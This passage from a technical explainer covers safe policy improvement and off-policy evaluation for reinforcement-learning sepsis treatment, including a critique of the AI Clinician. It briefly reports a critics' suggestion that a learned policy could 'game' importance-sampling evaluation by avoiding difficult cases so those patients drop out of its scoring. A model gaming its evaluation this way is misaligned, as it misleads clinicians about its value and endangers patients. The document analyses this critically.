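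where G is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated model.

For example, the AI Clinician uses 750 states and 25 actions. Many sepsis studies divide doses of fluids and vasopressors into 25 combinations, and *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still uses 25 actions. If the value is the probability of survival, V_max = 1. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, a margin of ten percentage points, before counting any estimated gain, requires a threshold of 682 million. Clinicians must have chosen a treatment in a given state at least that many times before the policy may use it there more often than they did.

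This is more than 30 million times the largest threshold used in the experiments. With the 48,795 decisions in *POLAR*'s sepsis data, no treatment in any state would qualify, and SPIBB would return current care everywhere. A threshold of 10 gives a margin of 826 on a probability that cannot change by more than 1. The theorem therefore does not explain the good results with low thresholds, which are evidence about the test problems.

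Laroche and colleagues suspect that one step in their proof is loose by a factor of two. Tightening that step would reduce the threshold to 170 million. The larger problem is the 2ˢ term from the Weissman inequality, which contributes 520 of the logarithm's total value of 533.

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces this term by breaking each transition into a chain of yes-or-no steps. The first step determines whether the patient moves to state 1. If not, the second determines whether the patient moves to state 2, and so on. Because each step has only two outcomes, the logarithm becomes ln(8S²A²/δ), which is 24 instead of 533. The chain appears only in the proof, and the algorithm stays the same. The threshold falls to 31 million, or to about 25 million with a second bound based on the beta distribution.

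The lower threshold is less certain for treatments with many possible outcomes, because a single transition may pass through hundreds of these steps, and the later steps rest on fewer records. If all 750 next states were equally likely, 31 million visits would still leave an average L1 distance of about 0.004, three times what the original proof allows for this margin. The lower threshold therefore depends on the errors in the small steps not accumulating. If each treatment could lead to only ten known states, the original proof alone would give a threshold of about 25 million visits.

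Wienhöft and colleagues call even their reduced thresholds infeasible in practice. A model with 100 states and 4 actions still needs more than 10 million records per state-action pair. In their experiments, they picked a low threshold for SPIBB, calculated the margin it implied, and used the smaller thresholds their own bounds gave for the same margin. On the grid problem, the policy began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data.

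### Barring dangerous actions

SPIBB assumes that the baseline is acceptable wherever the policy copies it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) drops that assumption by adding a shield, a rule that removes actions before the learner chooses among them. The analyst specifies which states to avoid, which to reach, and which transitions are possible. The method uses the records to estimate an interval for each transition probability. For every action in every state, it then calculates the worst-case probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target state, or of never reaching one, assuming the safest available choices afterwards. The shield bars any action for which this probability exceeds a limit θ. It also applies to the baseline, dividing the probability of barred actions equally among the permitted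 ones.

In the shock unit, the goal is to reach recovery and avoid death. At 90% joint confidence, the worst-case risk of death is about 68% for A and 80% for one use of B followed by A. The benchmark limit of 20% would bar both drugs, so no shield would exist. Any limit between 68% and 80% would bar B and leave only the policy of always giving A. B would be barred because it has few records, even though it has the better estimated outcomes.

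Improvement is also now measured against the shielded baseline rather than current care, and that baseline may be worse. In the shock unit, it is worse by at most the 0.06 calculated above, because clinicians seldom add B. The loss could be much larger in a unit where a barred treatment was common and effective.

The limit θ applies to each decision separately, without counting risks already taken. Suppose one action carries a 10% risk of death and otherwise returns the patient to a state where a safe treatment is available. A limit of 20% permits this action every time, but a policy that chooses it ten times in a row has a 65% risk of death. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a stronger result for a different shield. Under mild assumptions, that shield permits only safe policies and permits every policy that is safe throughout the uncertainty set.

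Galesloot and colleagues ran SPIBB with and without the shield on four simulated problems, 1,000 times each, with thresholds of 3 to 7. The shield helped most when data were scarce. On the largest problem, a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. But the baselines chose at random at least half the time. Clinicians already avoid obviously dangerous treatments, so a shield would remove less from their practice.

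### What counts as current care

Hospitals know their patients' outcomes more precisely than they know the rule that clinicians followed. The shock unit's recovery rate of 67% has a standard error of only four percentage points. But to copy current care, SPIBB needs the rule itself, meaning the probability of every treatment in every state.

Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, use the observed frequencies instead. They prove that the guarantee still holds if the analyst lowers the confidence slightly and adds

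(2R_max/(1 − γ)) · √((3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′))/(2N))

to the margin, where R_max is the largest reward, N is the number of patients and δ′ controls the confidence in the estimated baseline. With 750 states and 25 actions, this addition exceeds the largest possible value until there are about 112,500 patients. For the 16,265 patients in *POLAR*, it is 2.6 times the largest possible value. The bound is probably pessimistic, because SPIBB lost little performance in their simulations when it had to estimate the baseline.

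Some sepsis research handles the problem less formally. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) trains a neural network to imitate clinicians, then improves the resulting policy in small steps. Small steps tend to keep the policy close to current practice, but they do not guarantee that it performs at least as well.

The estimated frequencies are also averages over many clinicians. If each of the unit's ten physicians made 92 decisions and only one ever added B, an average of 2.2% would mean that physician added it 22% of the time. If half the physicians achieved a recovery rate of 0.72 and the other half 0.62, a policy with a value of 0.68 would improve on the unit's average of 0.67 but be worse for patients who would have seen the better half. The hospital could use the better physicians as its baseline, but it would have fewer records and would need to check that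 their higher recovery rate was not due to treating less ill patients.

SPIBB's proof also requires the baseline to have produced the data. Current care may not meet that requirement if practice has changed since the hospital made the records. When Laroche and colleagues collected data with random actions instead of the baseline, SPIBB still did better than the competing methods, but it was not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 recorded courses.

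The guarantee still holds when current care is poor, but doing no worse than poor care is of little use to the patient. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), which trains a language model to recommend sepsis treatment, finds that clinicians dosed more cautiously than earlier learned policies but sometimes gave too little. If clinicians seldom gave the higher dose that a group of patients needed, the number of recorded cases would stay below the threshold and SPIBB would copy the underdosing. On randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, Laroche and colleagues found SPIBB too conservative on small datasets, where the naive learner did better.

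An average improvement can also hide harm to some patients. Suppose a new policy raises the chance of recovery from 0.67 to 0.70 for nine patients in ten and lowers it to 0.50 for the tenth. The average rises to 0.68, so the policy passes the test.

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) offers partial protection by requiring the new policy to be no worse than the baseline, up to a margin, on each of several rewards, such as survival and freedom from a side effect. The guarantee holds from every state, so gains for patients in one state cannot offset large losses in another. It also limits the harm from choosing the wrong weights for the rewards. The paper applies the method to treating sepsis with fluids and vasopressors.

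Their method uses a softer version of SPIBB, which permits small changes even to rare actions. In each state, it adds up the changes in action probabilities, weighted by each action's error bound, and keeps the total below ε. The margin is εV_max/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, a margin of a tenth of V_max requires ε = 0.005. With the shock unit's error bounds, this ε would let the share of decisions with B rise from 2.2% to 2.8%.

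The guarantee accounts only for patient differences recorded in the state. If the shock unit's model puts every patient in shock into one state, the guarantee covers only their average, so patients with kidney disease could still do worse under the new policy. Adding kidney disease to the state would protect them separately, but it would also divide B's 20 decisions between two groups.

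## Can the records alone certify what the policy is worth?

The guarantees so far depend on how the policy was learned, for example on SPIBB's copying of current care. But a hospital may have a finished policy from another source and want to know its value before any patient receives it. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from records made under another. To evaluate always adding drug B, the shock unit would ideally look at patients who received B at every decision, but its clinicians chose B at only one decision in 46.

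### Reweighting the patients

Importance sampling keeps the recorded patients and changes how much each one counts. If the new policy would produce a patient's course of treatment three times as often as the clinicians did, that patient counts three times. The weight of patient i is

wᵢ = Π π(aₜ | sₜ)/β(aₜ | sₜ),

where the product runs over all of the patient's decisions. If Gᵢ is the patient's total discounted reward, the estimate from n patients is

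V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ.

The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the method needs no model of the illness. It does need coverage, the right β, and no unrecorded factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. Errors in β multiply, so an estimate that is 10% too low at every decision makes the weight of a 13-decision course 3.9 times too large.

If a dataset merges patients whom the clinicians could tell apart, the right β can be impossible to recover. Suppose half the patients in shock had a 1 in 25 chance of receiving B and the other half had a 1 in 288 chance, for an average of 1 in 46. If the records do not separate the two groups, every patient given B has a weight of 46, and the first group supplies 92% of the estimate instead of half. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves, for a single decision,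 that the records determine a policy's value only if all the histories merged into one record have the same correct weight, no matter how many patients are added.

Even with the right β, the weights can be extreme. For always-B, only patients given B at every decision count, and their weight is 46 for a course of one decision, 2,116 for two and about 206 million for five. If clinicians add B independently at each decision, about one in 2,100 two-decision courses uses only B, as do about five in a billion five-decision courses. In 63% of possible draws of 139 patients, nobody treated only with B recovers, and the estimate is 0. One patient who recovers after a single decision with B raises it to 46/139 = 0.33. The estimate is supposed to be a probability, but one patient who recovers after five decisions with B would raise it to 1.5 million.

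The estimate still averages 0.75 over all possible draws, the value the observed frequencies imply. But four-fifths of that average comes from patients who received B at least twice and nothing else, and about one in 13,000 of the unit's patients would fit that description.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V̂ = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The result is a weighted average of observed outcomes, so it always falls within their range. It is biased, but the bias disappears as the number of records grows. For always-B, the formula is undefined in 54% of draws because every weight is 0. In most other draws only one patient has a nonzero weight, so the estimate is exactly 0 or 1.

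The patients who count, those treated only with B, also have unusually short courses. For 98% of them the course is a single decision, whereas a course under always-B would last five decisions on average. This doesn't matter in the invented example, where everyone in shock has the same prospects. In a real unit, patients who leave quickly tend to be healthier, so their outcomes make the policy look better than it is.

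### How long stays use up the sample

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information as the reweighted records. The usual formula is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

It gives about 119 of the 139 patients for always-A. For always-B, it cannot exceed the number of patients treated only with B, which averages 0.6.

The share of recorded treatment courses that match the policy throughout shrinks exponentially with the length of stay. Suppose a policy agrees with the clinicians at 90% of decisions, independently each time. It matches 59% of five-decision courses but only 15% of courses lasting 18 decisions, or three days. With 50% agreement, it matches 3% of the shorter courses and 0.0004% of the longer ones.

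In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found that, on average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients with sepsis matched a learned policy and so had a non-zero weight. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always takes the clinicians' most common action, which is as close to their practice as a policy without randomness can be, matched only 167 patients.

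Gottesman and colleagues recommend inspecting the weights before trusting any estimate, and evaluating policies that give several treatments some probability. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) describes a common shortcut called softening, which gives the recommended action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others. With ε = 0.01, the number of shock-unit patients with a non-zero weight for always-B rises to 139, which is all of them. But a patient whose only decision was B still has about 4,500 times the weight of one whose only decision was A. If the records contain just one such B patient, the formula gives an effective sample size close to 1.

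### Regression instead of matching

Fitted Q-evaluation, the repeated regression introduced earlier, does not need whole courses to match. It starts with Q̂₀ = 0, and each round fits

Q̂ₖ₊₁(s, a) ≈ r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q̂ₖ(s′, a′).

The sum runs over the actions the policy might take in the next state. After the last round, the analyst averages the predicted value over the patients' first states.

In the shock unit, the regression is a table of averages. The first three rounds give always-B values of 0.15, 0.27 and 0.37, and later rounds converge to 0.75. The estimate uses all 20 decisions with B, including those in courses that otherwise used A. The Markov assumption lets the method join pieces of different patients' courses.

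Its main error is therefore bias. If the state omits something important, or the regression extrapolates badly to treatments with few records, more rounds propagate the error without correcting it. Too few rounds also distort the result. After five, the estimate for always-B is 0.50. Like the naive learner's estimates, the result does not indicate when the data are thin.

Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. It begins with a predicted value, often from fitted Q-evaluation, and uses importance weights to correct the prediction errors. Rearranged, the estimate for one patient is

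V̂(s₀) + Σ γᵗWₜ[rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)],

where Wₜ is the patient's weight for the decisions up to time t. The weighted version first divides it by the average weight of all patients at that time. The bracket is the difference between what happened at one step and what the regression predicted.

The estimate converges to the true value if either β or Q̂ is correct, hence the name. If both are somewhat wrong, large weights can magnify the regression's errors. For always-B, the unweighted version starts at 0.75. A patient whose only decision was B raises the estimate by 46 × 0.25/139 = 0.08 if they recover, or lowers it by 46 × 0.75/139 = 0.25 if they die. The regression makes the estimate steadier, but one patient's outcome can still determine whether B looks better than A.

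### A lower bound with a stated confidence

Certifying a policy requires a lower bound on its value. In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed high-confidence off-policy evaluation to compute one. The method treats each patient's weighted reward, wᵢGᵢ, as one observation whose mean is the policy's value, and applies a concentration inequality to the sample average.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of patients needed, with the largest possible weight as the range of the observations. If every course in the shock unit ended after one decision, a 95% lower bound within 0.1 of the estimate for always-B would require 317,000 patients. If courses could last up to two decisions, it would require 670 million, and each further decision would multiply the number by another 2,116.

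Thomas and colleagues reduce the requirement by capping large observations. Rewards are never negative here, so capping can only lower the average, and a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. However, capping makes the bound looser. With a cap of 46, the lower bound for always-B would stay at or below about 0.15 however many patients the unit treated, apart from sampling error. A cap of 2,116 raises that limit to 0.27, but nearly half of this comes from the one patient in 13,000 who received B at least twice and nothing else.

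Exact bounds need so much data that *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) approximates them with the bootstrap. The analyst repeatedly resamples patients from the records with replacement, recomputes the policy's estimated value for each sample, and takes a low percentile of these estimates as the lower bound.

The bootstrap only resamples outcomes already in the records. Suppose the shock unit has one patient treated only with B, who recovered. Weighted importance sampling then estimates the value of always-B as 1 in every resample that includes this patient, and is undefined in the others. A single patient therefore produces a nominal 95% lower bound of 1 for always-B.

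### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician's evaluation relied on this combination of weighted importance sampling and the bootstrap. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built the system from 17,083 sepsis admissions to five intensive-care units at one teaching hospital. They extracted 48 variables in four-hour steps over up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis.

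A clustering algorithm produced the model's 750 states, and its 25 actions combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressor. The reward was +100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from the records and computed the model's best policy, allowing only treatments that clinicians had chosen fairly often.

They repeated the procedure with 500 different clusterings of 80% of the admissions. On the other 20%, they computed a 95% lower bound on each policy's value and kept the policy with the highest bound. They then tested that policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome because that database had no 90-day mortality figures.

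In this test, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. The policy recommended less fluid on average than the clinicians gave, and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with their 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Komorowski and colleagues claimed that the value of the AI Clinician's treatments was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians", and called for prospective trials.

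If we ignore discounting, a value of 84.5 corresponds to about 8% mortality. The same conversion gives 22% for the clinicians, but only 16.4% of the patients in the test database died in hospital, so the scale is at best a rough guide to mortality.

### What the critics found, and the reply

The AI Clinician paper shares three authors with Gottesman and colleagues' critique, which appeared a few months earlier. The critique used a similar sepsis model of the same size and compared several estimators over 50 random splits of the data. The unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. With a weighted doubly robust estimator, the learned policy scored higher than the clinicians. With a weighted estimator that did not use a model, the estimates varied so widely that this advantage disappeared, and never treating anyone appeared to be the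 best policy.

The reason is the selection of patients described above. To evaluate a policy of no treatment, importance sampling keeps only patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and these patients were less ill to begin with. The doubly robust estimator's values were too high for a different reason, which is that its model's values were too high. At the discount factor used, a policy that saved every patient after an average stay would be worth about 51 points. The model alone valued the learned policy at about 70 points, which would require every patient to survive and stays to be about half the average length.

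Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found the same warning sign in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of the 500 models, giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' practice. They also suggested that a learner could "game the system" by acting differently from clinicians in difficult cases, since those patients would then drop out of its evaluation. The AI Clinician could not learn to do this directly, because it optimized its policies in the estimated model without using importance weights. But selecting one of the 500 policies by its weighted score could still favour policies that happened to exclude difficult cases.

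Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agree in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the no-drug estimate rests on the healthiest patients. They argue that the AI policy does not share this problem because it recommends more vasopressors than clinicians gave. This answers the charge that the policy simply withholds treatment, but it does not show that patients whose treatment matched the AI policy throughout their stay resemble the other patients. In Gottesman and colleagues' similar model, the matching patients had much shorter stays.

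As a further check, the reply reports that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. That coverage is useful for methods that work one decision at a time, such as fitted Q-evaluation. Importance sampling, however, needs the whole course of treatment to match the policy. If each of 13 independent decisions had a 5% chance of matching, a full match would occur about once in 80 quadrillion courses.

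The second check tested the estimated model's fit by simulating the clinicians' own policy in it. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and simulated courses averaged 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42. But a model built from counts reproduces such averages almost automatically when it is compared with the records it was built from. In the shock unit, simulating current care returns exactly 93 recoveries per 139 patients and 6.6 decisions per patient, even if the Markov assumption is false. The check also provides little evidence about the AI policy, which visits different combinations of state and treatment.

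Jeter and colleagues' own experiment also has limits. Their version of the AI Clinician recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. But they trained it on 5,366 patients who all received both fluids and vasopressors, and they used one-hour time steps. Komorowski and colleagues point out in their reply that this made it a different model, and they also object to drawing conclusions from a single patient.

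The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations is weaker evidence than it appears. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their learned policy, and found a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero. They found similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Very ill patients receive very large doses, and most of the doses a policy can recommend are much smaller, so a large gap mainly identifies the sickest patients, whatever the policy recommends. Komorowski and colleagues add that their original plot averaged the gap over each patient's stay, so a litre too much followed by a litre too little counted as agreement.

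The reply acknowledges that weighted importance sampling is biased and that the bootstrap intervals may be too. It describes the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that is far from ready to recommend doses directly to patients.

### Ranking policies and measuring their value

Later sepsis studies often report several estimators, whose results can differ by far more than the improvement they are meant to detect. In Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, the learned policy scored 9.18 by weighted importance sampling and 18.42 by fitted Q-evaluation, while the clinicians scored 8.60 and 17.76. The learned policy scored higher by both methods, by 0.58 and 0.66, but the methods differ by about nine points on the value of either policy. The clinicians' value is easier to estimate because their results are in the records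 and need no reweighting, so unless the two scores use different scales, at least one method badly misestimates it. The two favourable results are also not independent, because they come from the same patients.

*Position* (2024), which calls for a reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment regimes, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The algorithms' performance varied considerably with the evaluation measure and the definitions of states, actions and rewards. A random policy sometimes scored higher than the learned ones. A study that reports one favourable combination of these choices therefore gives little evidence that its policy is better.

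With real patients, nobody knows which estimator is closest to the truth. Tang and Wiens therefore used a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate every policy's true value. The simulator has 1,440 states and eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. They trained 96 policies on 10,000 simulated patients, evaluated them on another 10,000, and repeated the experiment ten times. Survival scored 1 and death −1. They compared the estimated and true rankings of the policies by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

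| Estimator | Rank correlation | Behaviour of the estimates | Models to fit for 96 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 | Closest to the true values | 1,920 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 | Spread over almost the whole range | 1 |
| Estimated transition model | 0.66 | Near 0 for almost every policy | 1 set |
| Weighted doubly robust, using fitted Q-evaluation | 0.64 | Selected policy sometimes more than 0.5 below the best | 1,921 |

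The doubly robust estimator ranked policies less accurately than either of the methods it combines, despite its theoretical protection. Tang and Wiens suggest limited data, random outcomes and errors in the fitted models as likely reasons. Ranking policies by the values the learning algorithm assigned to them was much less accurate, with a rank correlation below 0.3.

Fitted Q-evaluation takes a lot of computation because it needs a new series of regressions for each policy. Tang and Wiens propose using weighted importance sampling to pick the most promising 24 of the 96 policies and fitted Q-evaluation to choose among those. This did as well as running fitted Q-evaluation on all 96, or slightly better, with about a quarter of the computation. The two-stage method did worse with only 500 evaluation patients, when the first stage became unreliable.

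A good ranking is enough to choose a policy but not to certify its value. The transition model ranked policies reasonably well but gave nearly all of them the same value, so a hospital would learn almost nothing by comparing that value with its current survival rate. The simulated records were also much more informative than clinical ones. In the main experiment, the simulated clinicians chose all eight treatments with equal probability, every measurement was exact and nothing was missing. When the clinicians instead chose the near-optimal treatment about 90% of the time, policy selection generally became slightly worse.

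### Testing a policy on the records that chose it

An interval for a fixed policy has its stated confidence because the policy does not depend on the records. Each 95% lower bound has a 5% chance of being too high, and keeping the highest of many bounds raises that chance, just as picking the higher estimate inflated the naive learner's value for B. If two policies are equally good and their estimates are independent and equally precise, the higher bound is too high 10% of the time. With 25 such policies, the highest bound is too high 72% of the time, and with 500 it is almost certain to be.

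The AI Clinician's 500 policies came from the same patients, so they were not independent, and the effect would have been smaller than with independent policies. Even so, the lower bound used to select the final policy could no longer have 95% confidence. Komorowski and colleagues addressed this problem by evaluating the policy on a second database after they had chosen it. But a new set of patients does not remove the weakness of the estimator.

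If the analyst chooses a policy using one set of records and evaluates it on a separate set, the second set is a fresh sample with respect to that policy. A bound that is valid for any fixed policy then applies, however extensively the analyst searched in the first set. Alternatively, the analyst can make the bounds for all the policies hold at once, for instance by dividing δ by the number of policies. For 500 policies and approximately normal estimates, each bound must then lie 3.7 standard errors below its estimate instead of 1.6. The analyst must also count every policy that could have been selected, which is difficult when a learning algorithm searches through millions.

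The second set can serve as an independent test only once. If a policy fails and the analyst revises it after seeing the result, the revised policy depends on the test data. Abdelwahed and colleagues therefore collect a new test set for every round of evaluation and add each round's training data to what they already have. Without new data, ten independent attempts at the 5% level would give at least one false pass 40% of the time. The same problem can arise across a field when many groups develop policies on one public database. By March 2019, Komorowski and colleagues had counted more than a dozen preprints using their sepsis dataset.

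Some of the estimator's components also need separate data. Tang and Wiens used the same validation patients to fit the regressions and compute the final estimates to make better use of the data, but they note that this may violate the independence that the theory requires.

Every split leaves fewer patients for each task. If the shock unit reserved half of its 139 patients for testing, the test set would contain about ten decisions with B and, on average, 0.3 patients treated only with B.

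## What is left of a guarantee when clinicians knew more than they recorded?

A separate test set does not help if the records lack information that the clinicians used. In the earlier case, the shock unit's clinicians favoured drug B for patients who seemed to be improving, but they did not record that impression. Suppose half the patients look better at each review, and the clinicians add B three times as often for them as for the others. Given B, a patient who looks better recovers within four hours with probability 0.18 and dies with probability 0.04. For the other patients, the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.08.

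If every patient received B, half would be of each kind. The chance of recovery would be 0.12 and the chance of death 0.06, so always adding B would have a value of 0.12/0.18 = 0.67, the same as the estimate for drug A. In the records, however, the patients who looked better account for three quarters of the decisions with B. This makes the recorded recovery rate 0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.15 and the recorded death rate 0.05. These are the unit's figures, and they give B a value of 0.75, so B's whole advantage comes from the choice of patients who received it.

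The clinicians' impression is an unmeasured confounder, a factor missing from the record that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Zhao describes the general problem in acute care, where the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the record only partly captures.

### Why more records do not help

Let u be the hidden factor. The true transition probability averages over all patients in state s:

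P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(u | s) P(s′ | s, a, u).

The records contain only the patients who received action a, so the estimate converges to

P_obs(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(u | s, a) P(s′ | s, a, u).

By Bayes' rule, P(u | s, a) equals P(u | s) times β(a | s, u)/β(a | s), where β is the clinicians' probability of choosing the action. This ratio is 1.5 for the patients who looked better and 0.5 for the others, regardless of the number of records.

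More records therefore only narrow the interval around the wrong number. With 139 patients, any reasonable 95% interval for B's value includes the true 0.67. With 13,900 patients and the same frequencies, the interval would run from about 0.71 to 0.79, which excludes it. Pessimistic penalties and count-based uncertainty sets also shrink as records are added.

The bias can go in either direction. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of experienced doctors who treat aggressively when they sense a severe underlying condition. Their patients do badly, so a beneficial treatment looks harmful.

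Confounding does not bias the estimated value of current care, because the records show its results directly. But a policy that copies the recorded frequency of B differs slightly from current care, because it would add B at random in one of every 46 decisions, without the impression that guided the clinicians. Methods that fall back on the baseline where data are scarce, such as SPIBB, therefore lose whatever that impression contributed. The loss is small when the treatment is as rare as B, but it could be large in a unit where clinicians rely on unrecorded signs for most decisions.

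### Limiting the hidden influence

If the hidden factor could have any influence at all, the records would reveal almost nothing about B. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, limit it with the marginal sensitivity model, an assumption that statisticians already used for single decisions. It states that knowing u changes the odds of receiving a treatment by at most a factor of Λ, the sensitivity parameter:

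1/Λ ≤ [β(a | s, u)/(1 − β(a | s, u))] / [β(a | s)/(1 − β(a | s))] ≤ Λ.

At Λ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. The odds of receiving B in the shock unit are 20 to 900, or 1 to 45. With Λ = 2, a patient's odds may lie between 1 to 90 and 2 to 45, depending on u, so the chance of receiving B is between 1 in 91 and about 1 in 24. The clinicians' impression in the example requires a Λ just above 2.

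To correct the records, the analyst would multiply each recorded outcome by the weight w = β(a | s)/β(a | s, u). Nobody knows this weight, but the model limits it. Write β for β(a | s) and β_u for β(a | s, u). The lower limit on the odds means that

(1 − β_u)/β_u ≤ Λ(1 − β)/β.

Adding 1 to both sides and multiplying by β gives the upper limit on the weight, and the same steps with the other inequality give the lower limit:

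β + (1 − β)/Λ ≤ w ≤ β + Λ(1 − β).

The weights for a given state and action must also average 1, because the corrected probabilities have to add up to 1.

With Λ = 2, the weights for B lie between 0.51 and 1.98. In the worst case, recovery has the lowest weight and death the highest. The chance of recovery falls to 0.15 × 0.511 = 0.077, the chance of death rises to 0.05 × 1.978 = 0.099, and the remaining probability is for continued shock. If a new hidden factor acts at every decision, B's worst-case value is 0.077/(0.077 + 0.099) = 0.44.

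The weights for A lie between 0.989 and 1.022, so its worst-case value is 0.66. Almost everyone received A, so there are few patients whose outcomes under A are unknown. Even with no limit on the hidden factor's influence, A's value could not fall below 0.58, which is what it would be if every patient given B would have died at once under A.

| Λ | Possible values, always A | Possible values, always B |
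|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1.24 | 0.66 to 0.67 | 0.66 to 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 to 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.66 to 0.67 | 0.44 to 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.26 to 0.96 |
| No limit | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.00 to 1.00 |

The two worst-case values are equal when 3(Λ + 45)² = 2(45Λ + 1)², which gives Λ = 1.24. A robust learner chooses B when Λ is below 1.24 and A when it is above. A hidden factor that moves a patient's chance of receiving B between 1 in 57 and 1 in 37 is therefore enough to reverse the recommendation.

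These ranges treat the observed frequencies as exact. With only 20 decisions, sampling error alone reduces B's guaranteed value to 0. If the unit collected more records in the same proportions, the guaranteed value at Λ = 2 would rise towards 0.44 but not exceed it.

### One confounded decision or many

Even with Λ fixed at 2, the figure of 0.44 and the resulting recommendation depend on whether the hidden factor influenced every decision or only one. Suppose it influenced only the first decision of each course and the estimates for all later decisions are correct. The worst-case value of always-B is then 0.077 + 0.824 × 0.75 = 0.69. The corresponding value for A is 0.67, so the learner would still recommend B.

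*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) allows only one confounded decision per course, because when hidden factors can affect every decision, the bias in an evaluation from even slight confounding can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. In importance sampling, for example, errors in the weights multiply across decisions. At Λ = 2, the correct weight for a course of five decisions with B may be anywhere from 0.03 to 30 times the usual one.

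Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, address processes with no fixed end. Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe that paper's method as limited to evaluating policies in small, discrete sets of states, under further assumptions.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou allow confounding at every decision but assume that it is memoryless, meaning that the hidden factor at the next review does not depend on the current state, treatment or hidden factor. Under this assumption, the recorded states still form a Markov decision process. The weight limits define a rectangular uncertainty set, so the robust Bellman equation applies.

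| Method | Decisions that the hidden factor may influence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Namkoong and colleagues | One per course | Bounds on the value of a fixed policy |
| Kallus and Zhou | Repeated decisions, in small discrete models with further assumptions | Bounds on the value of a fixed policy over an unlimited horizon |
| Bruns-Smith and Zhou | Every decision, with a fresh hidden factor each time | Bounds for a fixed policy, and a learned policy with a high worst-case value |

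Many clinical confounders last longer than four hours. A frail patient is still frail at the next review, and a doctor's impression carries over from one decision to the next. Bruns-Smith and Zhou call their assumption strong but point out that it implies the recorded states have the Markov property, which can be tested. If the unit's patients recover more slowly in their third day of shock than new arrivals on the same drug, the bound of 0.44 may not be valid. Passing the test would not prove the assumption, because a lasting factor's effect might be too weak to detect in 139 patients.

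### Learning a policy under confounding

To use the model with many clinical measurements, an analyst needs a way to find the worst case without listing every possible next state. Bruns-Smith and Zhou obtain a simple formula. Let ℓ be the lower limit on the weight. The worst-case average of the next state's value, including any immediate reward, is

ℓ × (the ordinary average) + (1 − ℓ) × (the average of the lowest 1/(1 + Λ) share of outcomes).

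For Λ = 2, the second average covers the worst third of outcomes. In the shock unit, that third consists of all the deaths under B and some of the cases that remained in shock. Since ℓ is 0.51 for B and 0.99 for A, the second average gets about half the weight in B's score and about a hundredth in A's.

Their algorithm adds this formula to fitted Q-iteration, the version of fitted Q-evaluation that also improves the policy. Each round first estimates the cut-off below which the lowest outcomes fall, then uses regression to predict the worst-case average. An error in the cut-off would normally carry over into the predicted values, so they add a correction term that averages zero when the cut-off is right and cancels most of the effect of a small error.

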